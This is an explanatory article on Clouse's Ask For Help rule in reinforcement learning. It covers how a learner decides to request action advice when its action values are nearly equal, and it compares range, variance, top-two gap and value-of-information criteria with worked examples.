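# Ask For Help in reinforcement learning: requesting advice when action values are nearly equal

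## Background: action values, exploration and advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The program (the learner) may also have a teacher, either a person or another program that already performs the task well, and can ask the teacher what to do next. A good suggestion can save a great deal of trial and error, but each question uses up something, such as a person's time or a robot's battery power, and in many situations the answer would change very little. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, proposed a rule called Ask For Help for deciding when to ask. The learner estimates how good each available action is and asks the teacher when those estimates are nearly equal. To judge this rule, one needs to know how the learner forms its estimates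 and what it does with the teacher's answer.

### States, rewards and action values

At each time step the learner observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that may be negative. A policy is a rule for picking actions. For every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The learner looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible in the long run, and most formulations weight later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise, called the return, is then

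r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for 8.1.

The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. That policy may be the learner's current one, including its mistakes, or the best possible one. A learner that knew the best policy's action values could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. In practice, the learner starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them from experience.

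Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this correction after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old value moves towards the target. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the learner takes next.

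Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained learners to reach a goal cell in a small grid, with a reward of 10 at the goal and −0.1 for every other step, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose such a learner moves right from a cell where it values that move at 2.0, receives −0.1, and lands in a cell where its best action value is 5.0. The Q-learning target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.4. This is 2.4 above the old value, so the value rises by a tenth of that difference, to 2.24. If the learner instead explores on its next move by taking an action it values at 3.0, the Sarsa target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.6, and the value rises only to 2.06.

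The difference can change what the learner does. In a standard textbook example, a grid has a cliff along one side, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff. A Q-learning agent that moves at random one time in ten learns the values of the shortest route, which runs right along the edge, so it keeps falling off. Sarsa takes the random moves into account, so it settles on a longer route further from the cliff.

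A table with one entry per state and action is enough for a small grid. Pac-Man has far too many states for a table, so Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, computed each action value as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest food pellet after a given move. The learner adjusts the weights, so one update changes the action values in many states, including states it has never visited.

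### Exploration and rare rewards

A learner that always took its highest-valued action might never discover that another action is better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) exploration, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-valued one. Mesto and Cruz started with ε = 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.995 after every episode (one complete run at the task) until it reached 0.01, which takes about 600 episodes.

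This works adequately when rewards are frequent. Suppose instead that the only reward is 10 at the goal, and that all action values start at zero. Until the learner first reaches the goal, every target is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so no value changes and the learner moves at random. When it reaches the goal, only the value of the last move rises, by 0.1 × 10 = 1. On a later run, the value of the move before it rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, and so values spread back from the goal one move at a time.

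Random wandering can take very long. A learner that starts at the closed end of a corridor and steps forwards or backwards with equal chance needs on average n² moves to reach a cell n steps away, or 10,000 moves for a distance of 100. Wandering takes much longer when errors undo progress. If one of two actions at each step sends the learner back to the start, a learner choosing at random needs 2,046 moves on average to get ten right in a row, while one advised by a teacher could do it in ten.

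Random exploration can also take robots a long time. The tutorial *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, by Brys and Taylor, reproduces simulations by Smart and Kaelbling from 2002, in which a robot drove forwards and steered at random until it found its first reward. When the robot started one metre from the goal, pointing straight at it with no obstacles, it got there within a simulated week in 46.2% of runs. From three metres, it succeeded in 18.7% of runs, and the successful runs took 6.54 hours on average. Smart and Kaelbling conceded that a better-informed way of choosing actions might do better. Still, their real robot, which first learned from a person driving it with a joystick, finished all its training on a harder version of the task, with an obstacle, in about two hours.

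### How the learner uses advice

Action advice is the simplest form of help, in which the teacher names one action for the current state. Torrey and Taylor favour it because the teacher and learner need to share only a set of actions; the two can use different learning algorithms and describe the state in different ways.

The learner executes the suggested action, observes the reward and the new state, and then updates its values. Amir, Kamar and colleagues state in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that the learner uses the same update rule for advised actions as for those it chooses itself. Mesto and Cruz's learner, for instance, takes the teacher's action if it has received one and otherwise chooses ε-greedily. Torrey and Taylor call advice "a particularly lucky form of exploration", which is about right, because the teacher influences which actions the learner tries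 but the learner still draws its conclusions from the rewards.

A single piece of advice may produce one good move and some information without yet changing which action the learner prefers. Suppose that in the earlier cell, where the learner values moving right at 2.0, it values moving up at 2.4. Without advice, it would usually go up. If the teacher suggests right and the learner complies, the Q-learning update raises the value of moving right to 2.24. That is still below 2.4, so the learner will again prefer up on its next visit. If the teacher repeats the suggestion and the learner's estimate for the next cell hasn't changed, the value of moving right rises to 2.456 and the learner now prefers it.

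Torrey and Taylor found that learners with optimistic starting values (higher than the task can deliver) benefited much less from advice than learners with pessimistic ones. The grid above illustrates why. If every action value starts at 20, one advised step lowers the advised action's value to 19.79, so the learner next tries actions it has not yet taken. If every value starts at −5, the same step raises the advised action's value to −4.96, just above the others, so the learner repeats it.

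Other designs give the advice more influence. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) performs the ordinary update and then raises the advised action's value above all the others in that state by at least a small margin, so the learner immediately prefers that action. However, the action values no longer come from reward alone, and the learner needs further experience to correct the errors that bad advice introduces.

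Good advice can also come from a teacher whose action values do not fit the learner. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that a teacher's action value is correct only if the learner goes on acting as the teacher would, and a beginner usually won't. In the cliff example, the path along the edge is best for a teacher that never takes random steps, but a learner that still does would be better off further inland.

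Advice can also be wrong. Researchers often simulate this with an artificial teacher that has a fixed chance of being available and of being right. For example, *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) sets the frequency of advice at 0.5 and its accuracy at either 1.0 or 0.9. Mesto and Cruz varied both settings from 0.2 to 1.0 in a grid whose goal moved every ten episodes, and report that learning broke down when either fell below 0.6. This was a severe test because a mistaken teacher always named the worst action according to its own action values, whereas a human might name the second best.

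Learning from both advice and reward differs from copying a demonstrator. A program that only copies treats each recorded choice as the right answer for that state and tries to generalise to others. It receives no reward, so it cannot discover that a demonstrated action was poor, and Brys and Taylor note that demonstrations may also leave parts of the state space uncovered. A learner that receives advice as well as reward can use the reward to correct its teacher's mistakes. In some of Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the teachers used a crude description of the game that limited them to about 2,600 points per episode, while the learners had a better one that allowed about 3,800. With well-timed advice, these learners improved faster and later outscored their teachers.

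The two approaches are easy to combine. In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues start with a policy trained on demonstrations and then update it by reinforcement learning. Brys and Taylor combine them similarly in Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two others. A person played 20 episodes, less than three minutes in all, and the researchers condensed that play into four rules that guided the learner's early choices. Learners with the rules needed between 7.9 and 10.1 simulated hours of training, depending on how they used them, to hold the ball for 14 seconds on average, compared with 13.5 hours for learners without them. The rules mostly shortened training. Final performance was much closer, and every group ended up better than the human.

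### Who starts the exchange

Either the learner or the teacher can initiate advice. The survey *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) breaks a learner-driven exchange into steps. The learner acts by its current policy, decides to ask, and sends a query, which may include its view of the state or the action it intends to take. The teacher then judges whether an answer is worthwhile and, if so, sends one, which the learner combines with what it already knows. In a teacher-driven exchange, the learner sends no query, so the teacher has to watch the learner and choose when to advise. In one common version, which *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls mistake correction, the teacher monitors the learner constantly and steps in whenever the learner's choice differs from its own.

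The teacher usually knows better which moments matter, but watching constantly demands a lot of its attention. The learner can leave the teacher undisturbed most of the time, but it has to decide when to ask using estimates that it is still learning. Amir and colleagues therefore propose a joint approach in which the learner asks for the teacher's attention and the teacher looks at the state and decides whether to advise. *Teaching on a Budget* adds a fixed limit on the number of suggestions, called the advice budget. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network computes the action values, *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies learner-initiated advice as the main choice.

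The burden of asking for advice depends on the setting. Da Silva and colleagues list bandwidth and battery power for machines, and limited attention and tedium for people. Amir and colleagues add that watching the learner and answering it are separate burdens. Someone sitting in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the length of the teaching period hardly matters, but each moment of watching the road takes effort, and taking the wheel takes more. An expert who comes into a laboratory to train a robot will care mostly about how soon the session is over. Following advice also worsens the learner's performance on any part of the task where it has already found a better policy than the teacher's.

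### Value range and top-two gap

A rule that tells the learner to ask when its action values are "nearly equal" needs a way to measure nearness. Two measures recur in the literature. The value range is the highest action value in a state minus the lowest:

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The top-two gap is the highest action value minus the second highest. With two actions, it equals the highest value minus the lowest. With more actions, the two measures can differ greatly, as these invented values for a grid with four moves show.

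| State | Up | Right | Down | Left | Value range | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Beside a cliff | 5.0 | 4.9 | −60.0 | 4.8 | 65.0 | 0.1 |
| Room with one exit | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Beside the cliff, one move is disastrous and the other three are about equally good. A learner that asks when the value range is below 1 will ask only on the open floor. If it uses the top-two gap with the same threshold, it will also ask beside the cliff, even though by its own estimates the disastrous move is clearly the worst and the other three hardly differ.

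Both measures are in units of reward, so a threshold does not carry over from one task to another. A difference of 5 is half the reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the grid, but only 2.5% of the 200 points for eating a ghost in Pac-Man.

The meaning of the value range also depends on whose action values are subtracted. Torrey and Taylor credit the range to Clouse, who computed it from the learner's half-trained values as a rough sign of the learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor computed it from a fully trained teacher's values and took it to show how much the choice of action matters in a given state.

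## Clouse's Ask For Help, 1992 to 1996

Ask For Help (1996) was Clouse's second method for using a teacher in reinforcement learning. In the first, which Clouse and Utgoff described in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), the trainer watched the learner and decided when to suggest an immediate action. Also in 1992, Long-Ji Lin at Carnegie Mellon University published a different method, in which a person played through the task beforehand and the learner studied the recording. The learner could not signal that it was unsure in either of these earlier methods.

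### Help when progress stalls

Clouse and Utgoff's learner had two parts, following the ACE/ASE design that Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983. One part, the critic, learns to predict future reward. The other part picks the actions, and becomes more likely to repeat an action if things turn out better than the critic predicted and less likely if they turn out worse. Researchers now call this design an actor-critic. Both parts keep eligibility traces, a fading record of recent experience, so that a reward also affects what the learner learns about the moves that led up to it. If the record fades by a tenth at each step, a move made five steps before the last one gets 59% of the correction the last one gets.

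According to Sheppard and Salzberg's *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms*, Clouse and Utgoff monitored the learner's overall progress and reset the traces in both parts when performance failed to improve. An outside teacher then supplied explicit actions to turn the learning in a new direction. The reset presumably kept the moves that had got the learner stuck from sharing the credit for whatever the teacher's actions achieved.

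A stall in overall performance is easy to notice, but it shows little about where the learner performs poorly. A learner that has mastered nine rooms of a building and keeps getting lost in the tenth can have the same flat learning curve as one that is mediocre everywhere. Someone therefore has to keep watching the learner and work out which moves to suggest.

The 1992 method led to a second line of research besides Ask For Help. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, Rosenstein and Barto (2002) credit Clouse and Utgoff, and independently Benbrahim and Franklin, with first combining an actor-critic with supervised learning (learning from examples of correct choices).

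### Lessons recorded in advance

Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, tested teaching on a survival game. The agent moved around a 25 by 25 grid with obstacles, 15 pieces of food and four enemies, which tended to chase the agent but were slightly slower. It started with 40 units of energy, used one on each move and gained 15 from each piece of food. The reward was 0.4 for eating, −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. The agent could see only its immediate surroundings.

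Lin made two lessons, each by playing one game as the agent in a hand-picked environment with a few instructive situations. Lin collected all the food while the program recorded every state, action and reward. After each of its own games, the learner replayed each lesson with a probability that fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over training, and updated its values as if it had just had the experience itself. Over 300 games, that works out at between 30 and 150 replays of each lesson.

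As with action advice, the learner judged the demonstrated moves by their results. Lin therefore argued that the teacher did not have to be an expert, though an expert would usually help the learner more.

Lin compared these learners with others that replayed only their own past games. In the first set of experiments, the lessons made almost no difference. All the learners in that set exploited the symmetry of the grid, so what they learned about moving north also applied to the other directions, and they did well without a teacher. In the second set, where learners could not exploit the symmetry, those with lessons improved faster but ended up at about the same level as those without. Lin's best learner, a Q-learner with lessons, collected all the food in 39.9% of 8,000 test games and averaged 12.1 pieces per game.

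Teaching made a much bigger difference to a robot that had to dock with a battery charger. The robot had to drive into the charger to get a tight connection, but on its own it quickly learned to avoid obstacles, so it never docked. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned rapidly. Asking only when action values are close might not have helped here, because the robot firmly preferred the wrong move.

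Lin's paper also contains a rule that resembles Clouse's, though it governs planning and involves no teacher. Some of the learners had a model of the game, a program that predicts the result of an action, and could try out moves in it. They tried out only those actions that they had more than a 2% chance of choosing, and skipped the exercise if just one action qualified. The chance of choosing an action with value Q was proportional to

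e^(Q/T)

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. For most of the Q-learners, 1/T rose from 20 to 60 during training. If only two actions are in contention, the weaker one then qualifies when its value is within about 0.19 of the stronger one's at the start, and within about 0.065 at the end. In other words, the learner consulted its model when the top-two gap was small, and its standard for "small" tightened over time.

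As Lin had predicted, the learners consulted the model less as training went on. However, the number of simulated actions never approached zero, because in many situations several actions were almost equally good. Consulting the model reliably helped only when the model was accurate. Learning was significantly faster with a perfect model, but in the first set of experiments, a Q-learner that had to build its own model did worse than one with no model. A learner that consults a teacher faces the same risk if the teacher gives poor advice.

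### The asking rule

Clouse's 1996 thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, starts from two ways of getting a program to perform multi-step tasks, such as solving a problem or controlling a machine. One is reinforcement learning, and the other is apprentice learning, in which the program learns from examples of a trainer's choices.

In a 1994 experiment by Sheppard and Salzberg, a simulated aircraft had to evade two missiles. One program stored the moves from its own successful flights and, in each new situation, copied the move from the most similar one in its memory. It struggled to escape more than 45% of the time. When it instead stored successful flights by a second program, which already escaped more than 90% of the time, it became nearly perfect with only 10,000 stored moves. This method still depended on trial and error, because the second program had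 needed about 16,000 simulated attacks to get that good.

Ask For Help takes suggested actions from a trainer and lets the learner judge them by the rewards that follow. Oliveira and Nunes (2005), in *Learning by Exchanging Advice*, describe Clouse's learners as Q-learning agents that ask for suggestions and perform the suggested actions. Torrey and Taylor add that the learner asks whenever its confidence, as judged by the value range, is low. Put together, these accounts give the following loop:

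1. The learner observes the current state and looks up its value for each available action.
2. It computes the value range.
3. If the range is below a threshold, the learner asks the trainer, which replies with one action.
4. Otherwise, the learner picks an action itself, usually the one with the highest value.
5. The learner performs the suggested or chosen action and observes the reward and the next state.
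6. It updates the value of that action by the Q-learning rule and returns to step 1.

The test in the second and third steps is the confusion criterion. Clouse also wrote a technical report in 1996 called *An introspection approach to querying a trainer*. "Introspection" is a fair description because the learner decides when to ask for help by examining its own estimates, whereas the 1992 method required someone to monitor its progress.

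A simple example shows how the learner comes to ask less often. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 10 at the far end and none elsewhere. The learner can move forwards or backwards, and all its values start at zero. Let α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the threshold be 0.5. The trainer always answers "forwards", and for simplicity the learner never explores.

On the first run, every value range is zero, so the learner asks in every cell. When it reaches the goal, the value of the last move rises to 1. The learner has never moved backwards from that cell, so the value of moving backwards is still 0. The range there is now 1, and the learner stops asking in that cell. One cell earlier, the value of moving forwards rises more slowly, to 0.09 after the second run, 0.25 after the third, 0.47 after the fourth and 0.73 after the fifth, so the learner asks there on five runs. It asks on ten runs in the cell before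 that.

The learner thus asks 16 questions in the last three cells. Ten of them are unnecessary, because the learner would move forwards without being told once the value of doing so is above zero. A threshold just above zero would have cut the total to six. With a less reliable trainer, though, it might be better for the learner to keep asking until the difference was larger.

### Range or variance

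Oliveira and Nunes describe Clouse's measure of closeness differently. They say Clouse treated a low variance among the action values as a sign of high uncertainty. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean.

With two actions, the variance of the action values is always a quarter of the squared range, so a learner could use either measure and, with a suitable threshold, ask for help in the same states. With four actions and a range of R, the variance can be anywhere from R²/8 to R²/4, so the two measures can lead the learner to ask in different states. For example, the values 5, 3, 3 and 1 have a variance of 2, while 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a variance of 4, although the range is 4 in both cases. A learner that asks when the variance is below 3 would ask only in the first case.

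The range and the variance differ less from each other than either does from the top-two gap. In the earlier example of the cell beside a cliff, the top-two gap was small, but the range and the variance were both large, with the variance at about 790. The two measures also scale differently, so multiplying all the rewards by ten requires raising the threshold for the range tenfold and the threshold for the variance a hundredfold.

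Clouse more likely used the range than the variance. Torrey and Taylor attribute an explicit formula to Clouse, whereas Oliveira and Nunes mention variance only in passing and may just mean that the values were close together.

### Expert, moderately skilled agent or peer

Accounts of the trainer differ too. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa write in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that Clouse used an automated teacher and assumed it was moderately expert. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) place the thesis in research on learning from experts, and contrast this with their own focus on non-expert teachers. Oliveira and Nunes write that the learners ask other agents "of the same type".

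A Q-learning program that trains for a while, stops, and then answers a newcomer's questions would fit all these descriptions. It is the same type of agent as the newcomer and has learned far more, but its policy may still be far from the best. A group of beginners that learn side by side and advise each other would not fit. Da Silva and colleagues list the thesis among methods that rely on a single teacher with a fixed policy, and present learners that advise each other as their own departure from that work.

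The trainer's skill affects how to interpret Clouse's results. If too much advice harms the learner, the trainer's mistakes could explain the harm when the trainer is moderately skilled, but not when it is an expert.

### The maze

Clouse's tasks for Ask For Help included a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Oliveira and Nunes report that advice improved the learners' average performance. Neither they nor da Silva and colleagues say how large the gain was or how many questions the learners asked to achieve it.

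An improvement over learning alone shows that the advice was useful, but the learner might have done just as well by asking at random moments. Testing the confusion criterion itself would require comparing a learner that uses it with one that receives the same number of suggestions at random times.

Torrey and Taylor ran a related comparison when they reused Clouse's maze in 2012. They let each teacher train for only 20 episodes, so that its expertise was limited, and averaged the results over 100 pairs of teacher and learner. Here the teacher decided when to advise. One kind of teacher gave advice with the same probability in every state, and this probability shrank over time. The other kind took account of experience. It counted how often it had changed its own action values in a state, and how often the learner had done so. At the best setting in the maze, the probability of advice was

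1 − (learner's count ÷ teacher's count)

up to a maximum that also shrank over time. If the teacher had made 20 updates in a state and the learner five, the probability would be 0.75, or the current maximum if that was lower. Once the learner had caught up, the advice in that state stopped. The teacher also kept quiet in states where it had no experience of its own.

Learners with either kind of teacher did better than learners without one. The two kinds of teacher were about equally effective, but the selective ones gave about a hundredth as much advice. Torrey and Taylor explain that the maze lacks critical decision points, so the timing of advice matters less. In such a task, a good asking rule may save the teacher much effort without making the learner any faster. The experiment does not show whether Clouse's rule would save as much, since the selective teachers went by experience and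 ignored the value range.

### When advice becomes excessive

da Silva and colleagues report that Clouse reached a less comfortable conclusion, that too much advice may hamper the learner's performance. They do not say how much was too much, or why it did harm. Other researchers have suggested two reasons why it might.

The first is a mismatch between teacher and learner. Torrey and Taylor warn that too much advice could hinder a learner that differs enough from its teacher. Their 2013 Pac-Man experiments involved too little advice to test this warning. No teacher made its learner worse, but each was limited to 1,000 suggestions, roughly half the number of moves in a single well-played episode.

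The other explanation is that a learner explores less when it follows advice. In their own work on agents that advise each other, Oliveira and Nunes found that exchanging information improved average performance and helped some agents escape poor solutions, but could also keep successful agents from finding better ones.

Both problems can arise with a moderately skilled trainer. Suppose the trainer knows a 12-step route through a maze, the shortest route takes ten steps, and the only reward is 10 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 3.14 for the trainer's route and 3.87 for the shortest one. A learner that asks at every step will follow the trainer's route each time. Its estimates for that route become more accurate, but it gains no experience of the shortest one. When the advice stops, the learner prefers the trainer's route and has to find the better one by random exploration.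 That could take a long time if its exploration rate has been falling, as it does in many training schedules.

An expert trainer would not teach the learner an inferior route, but heavy advice could still leave gaps in the learner's experience. A learner guided at every step rarely strays from the best path. If a random move or the environment later takes it off that path, it may reach a state it has learned almost nothing about.

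The confusion criterion gives some protection against too much advice, because the learner stops asking in a state once the range of action values there is large enough. In the corridor, however, the range grew only because the learner kept making the suggested move and never tried the other one. The suggested move happened to be right, but if the trainer had suggested a second-best move that also led to the goal, the range would have grown in much the same way, and the learner would have stopped asking without ever trying the best move.

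## What nearly equal action values can mean

In the corridor, the learner's action values were nearly equal because it had not yet learned anything about its two moves. Action values can also be nearly equal because the learner has learned a lot and the actions really are about equally good. Under the confusion criterion, the learner asks for help in both cases, although a teacher's advice can help only in the first.

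### The rule and its variants

With θ (theta) as the threshold, a learner that follows the confusion criterion asks in state s if

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) < θ

One variant puts the variance of the action values on the left-hand side, and another puts the top-two gap there. Oliveira and Nunes used a more flexible version in a game where software agents chase a prey around a grid, choosing among nine moves. An agent treated its choice as unclear when its best n options all lay within a set distance of the very best. If Q₁ is the highest value in the state, Q₂ the second highest and so on, the agent asks when

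Q₁ − Qₙ < θ

With n = 2 this is the top-two rule, and with n equal to the number of actions it is Clouse's rule. With n = 3, an agent in the chasing game would ask whenever its three best moves had nearly equal values, however bad the other six were. For a given threshold, a smaller n never leads to fewer questions, because lowering n never widens the gap between the best and nth-best values.

All these measures grow with the rewards, so rescaling the rewards changes where the learner asks, even though the best action in each state stays the same. In the earlier grid example, the range was 0.2 on the open floor, 4.1 in the room with one exit and 65 beside the cliff. With θ = 5, the learner asks on the open floor and in the room. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by 10, the ranges become 2, 41 and 650, and the learner asks only on the open floor. Dividing the original rewards by 20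 instead makes the largest range 3.25, so the learner asks everywhere.

Dividing the range by the highest action value would solve this problem, but adding a constant to every reward would then change the result. Suppose a task never ends, γ = 0.9, and the designer adds 1 to every reward. Every action value rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Two actions worth 10 and 8 are now worth 20 and 18, so the relative difference has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the choice matters as much as before.

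The designer has to find out what ranges are typical of the task. Torrey and Taylor plotted the range for trained agents over a typical episode. It ran from roughly 50 to 200 in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and from about 0 to 500 in Pac-Man. With a threshold of 40, the Mountain Car agent would hardly ever ask for help. Its reward is −1 per step, and one wrong push rarely adds 50 steps, so part of its range probably comes from pessimistic starting values that the agent never corrected for actions it seldom took. A wide range can therefore also be a sign of inexperience.

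### Four states with the same threshold

Each invented state below has three actions, A, B and C. The true values are the action values under the best possible policy. The gain is the true value of the best action, which a perfect teacher would name, minus the true value of the learner's choice.

| State | Estimates (A, B, C) | True values (A, B, C) | Value range | Top-two gap | Gain from advice |
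|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited | 0, 0, 0 | 80, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Indifferent | 50, 49, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong | 60, 20, 20 | 30, 90, 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| One disaster | 50, 49, −100 | 50, 49, −100 | 150 | 1 | 0 |

With θ = 5, a learner using the value range asks for help in the unvisited and indifferent states but not in the other two. A variance rule with a threshold of 5 gives the same result in these four states.

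Clouse's rule suits situations like the unvisited state. The learner has no reason to prefer any action, so without advice it picks at random and gets 33.3 on average. If it asks for help, the teacher recommends A, which is worth 80.

In the indifferent state, the learner asks for advice that cannot matter. A stricter threshold would only delay the questions. With θ = 0.5, the learner would not ask at first, but as its estimate for B improved from 49 towards 50, the range would shrink below 0.5 and it would start asking. A learner with perfect estimates would ask on every visit to this state, at any threshold above zero.

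The learner loses the most reward in the confidently wrong state, where it takes A and gets 30 when it could have had 90. Errors like this can come from a run of lucky rewards, or from features that the state shares with others where A is a good choice. More experience may not correct the error. Suppose the learner never explores, α = 0.1, and the target of each update equals the true value of the action taken. The estimate for A then falls from 60 towards 30, still above the 20 for B, so the learner never tries B. The range falls from 40 towards 10, still above the threshold, so the learner never asks for help either. A teacher who stepped in without being asked would have to suggest B on nine visits before the learner preferred it.

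In the state with one disaster, as beside the cliff, only a learner using the top-two gap asks, but it would have chosen A anyway. Even confusing A with B would have lost it only 1. The value range gives the better decision here because it includes C. Before the learner knows about the disaster, while its estimates are all 0, it asks under either rule, and advice improves on a random choice by 50.3 on average.

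Advice can still help here if the learner explores at random. With ε = 0.2, the learner picks a random action on one visit in five, and a third of those picks are C. It loses about 10 per visit on average as a result, and following the teacher would prevent this loss. However, its value estimate for C is already very low, so it could avoid the loss without asking for advice by not exploring C.

The estimates in the unvisited and indifferent states look much the same, but they are based on different amounts of experience. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from too little experience and shrinks with more of it. The value range does not measure it, since three estimates of 50 have a range of zero whether the learner has tried each action a thousand times or never.

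Measuring general uncertainty would not be enough either. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) warns that a state with very noisy rewards can have a high total variance even though every plausible model of the task favours the same action. For instance, if action A gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal chance and action B gives 0 or 60, a learner that has tried both many times cannot predict its next reward, but it knows that A is better, so a teacher could not improve its choice. The paper's test for a question is whether a possible answer would change the decision by enough to outweigh the cost of asking.

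### What an answer is worth

That test can be written as a formula. Suppose the learner has a belief about the true value V(a) of each action, in the form of a probability distribution, and let E stand for the average over these beliefs. Without advice, the learner can do no better than take the action with the highest average, which gives it max E[V(a)]. A perfect teacher names whichever action is really best, so with advice the learner gets max V(a). It does not know in advance what that will be, but on average it expects E[max V(a)]. The value of advice for this one decision is therefore

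E[max V(a)] − max E[V(a)]

This is never negative, because the best action is at least as good as any action the learner could have settled on beforehand.

For example, suppose two actions are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, independently of each other. Without advice, the learner's expected value is 50 whichever action it picks. The better action is worth 100 unless both are worth 0, which has a one in four chance. Advice that identifies the better action therefore raises the expected value to 75, so the advice is worth 25.

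Bell-shaped (normal) beliefs are more realistic. Suppose that the learner's beliefs about A and B are independent and have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ (sigma), a measure of spread. Let D be the true value of A minus that of B. If the learner would otherwise take B, the advice gains it D when D is positive and nothing when D is negative. The value of advice is thus the average of D with all its negative values replaced by zero. D is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√2, and for such a distribution this average is the standard deviation divided by √(2π). The result is

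σ√2 ÷ √(2π) = σ ÷ √π ≈ 0.56σ

The answer is worth 11.3 when σ = 20 but only 0.06 when σ = 0.1. Under the confusion criterion, the learner would ask in both cases because its two estimates are exactly equal.

If the means differ by d, the value of advice is

s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s), where s = σ√2

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −x. With d = 10 and σ = 20, this comes to 28.3 × 0.375 − 10 × 0.362, or about 7.0. The table gives the value for other combinations.

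| σ of each belief | Equal means | Means 5 apart | Means 10 apart | Means 40 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

With θ = 5, the learner asks for advice when the means are equal and σ is 0.1, but not when the means are 10 apart and σ is 20, even though the answer would be worth over a hundred times as much in the second case.

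The table also shows when a threshold of 5 would be right. Suppose asking a question is as bad as losing 1 unit of reward. If σ is 5, the learner should ask when the means are less than about 5 apart. If σ is 20, it should ask when they are less than about 40 apart. If σ is 1, it should never ask, because the answer is worth only 0.56 even when the means are tied. In each row, the value of advice falls steadily as the means move apart, so some fixed threshold would be exactly right for two actions if the learner were equally uncertain in every state. The confusion criterion goes wrong because uncertainty varies from state to state.

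In *Bayesian Q-learning*, Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) used a similar calculation to decide which actions a learner should explore without a teacher. The learner kept a probability distribution for each action's value, rather than a single estimate, and updated it from experience. It then calculated how much it would gain on average by finding out one action's true value. Dearden and colleagues point out that this information is useful only if it changes what the learner does. That happens when an action that seemed inferior proves better than the action currently ranked best, or when the top-ranked action proves worse than the runner-up. The learner added the expected gain to the action's average value and took the action with the highest total. In their experiments, this method did better than the other exploration methods tested.

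Their work also shows why the learner's chance of being wrong is a poor guide to the value of a question. They compare two situations in which one action has a 60% chance of being better than the other. In one situation, that action might be far better, so the learner has much more to gain from finding out.

A teacher's suggestion can be worth more than learning one action's exact value, which is the information Dearden and colleagues consider. In the example with equal means and σ = 20, learning the exact value of A alone would be worth 8.0. The teacher's suggestion is worth 11.3, although it contains no numbers, because the teacher has compared both actions. With four equally uncertain actions instead of two, the suggestion is worth 20.6.

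An imperfect teacher's advice is worth less. Suppose the teacher names the worse of the two actions one time in ten, regardless of how much worse it is. When the means are equal and σ is 20, the value of following the advice drops from 11.3 to 9.0. When the means are 10 apart, it drops from 7.0 to 4.6. At that gap, always following the advice is worse than ignoring it if the teacher is right less than about 71% of the time. Real teachers' mistakes probably do less harm, since teachers are more likely to confuse actions that are close in value.

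The formula counts only the current decision, so it can undervalue advice that also improves the learner's later choices. In the confidently wrong state, a lasting correction would gain the learner 60 on every future visit. The formula also relies on the learner's beliefs being realistic. In that same state, the learner's estimates for A and B are 40 apart, so even with a σ of 20 it would value the answer at only about 1. A more sophisticated calculation based on the same beliefs would not reveal the error to a learner that is confident and badly wrong.

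### Shorter time steps make everything look equal

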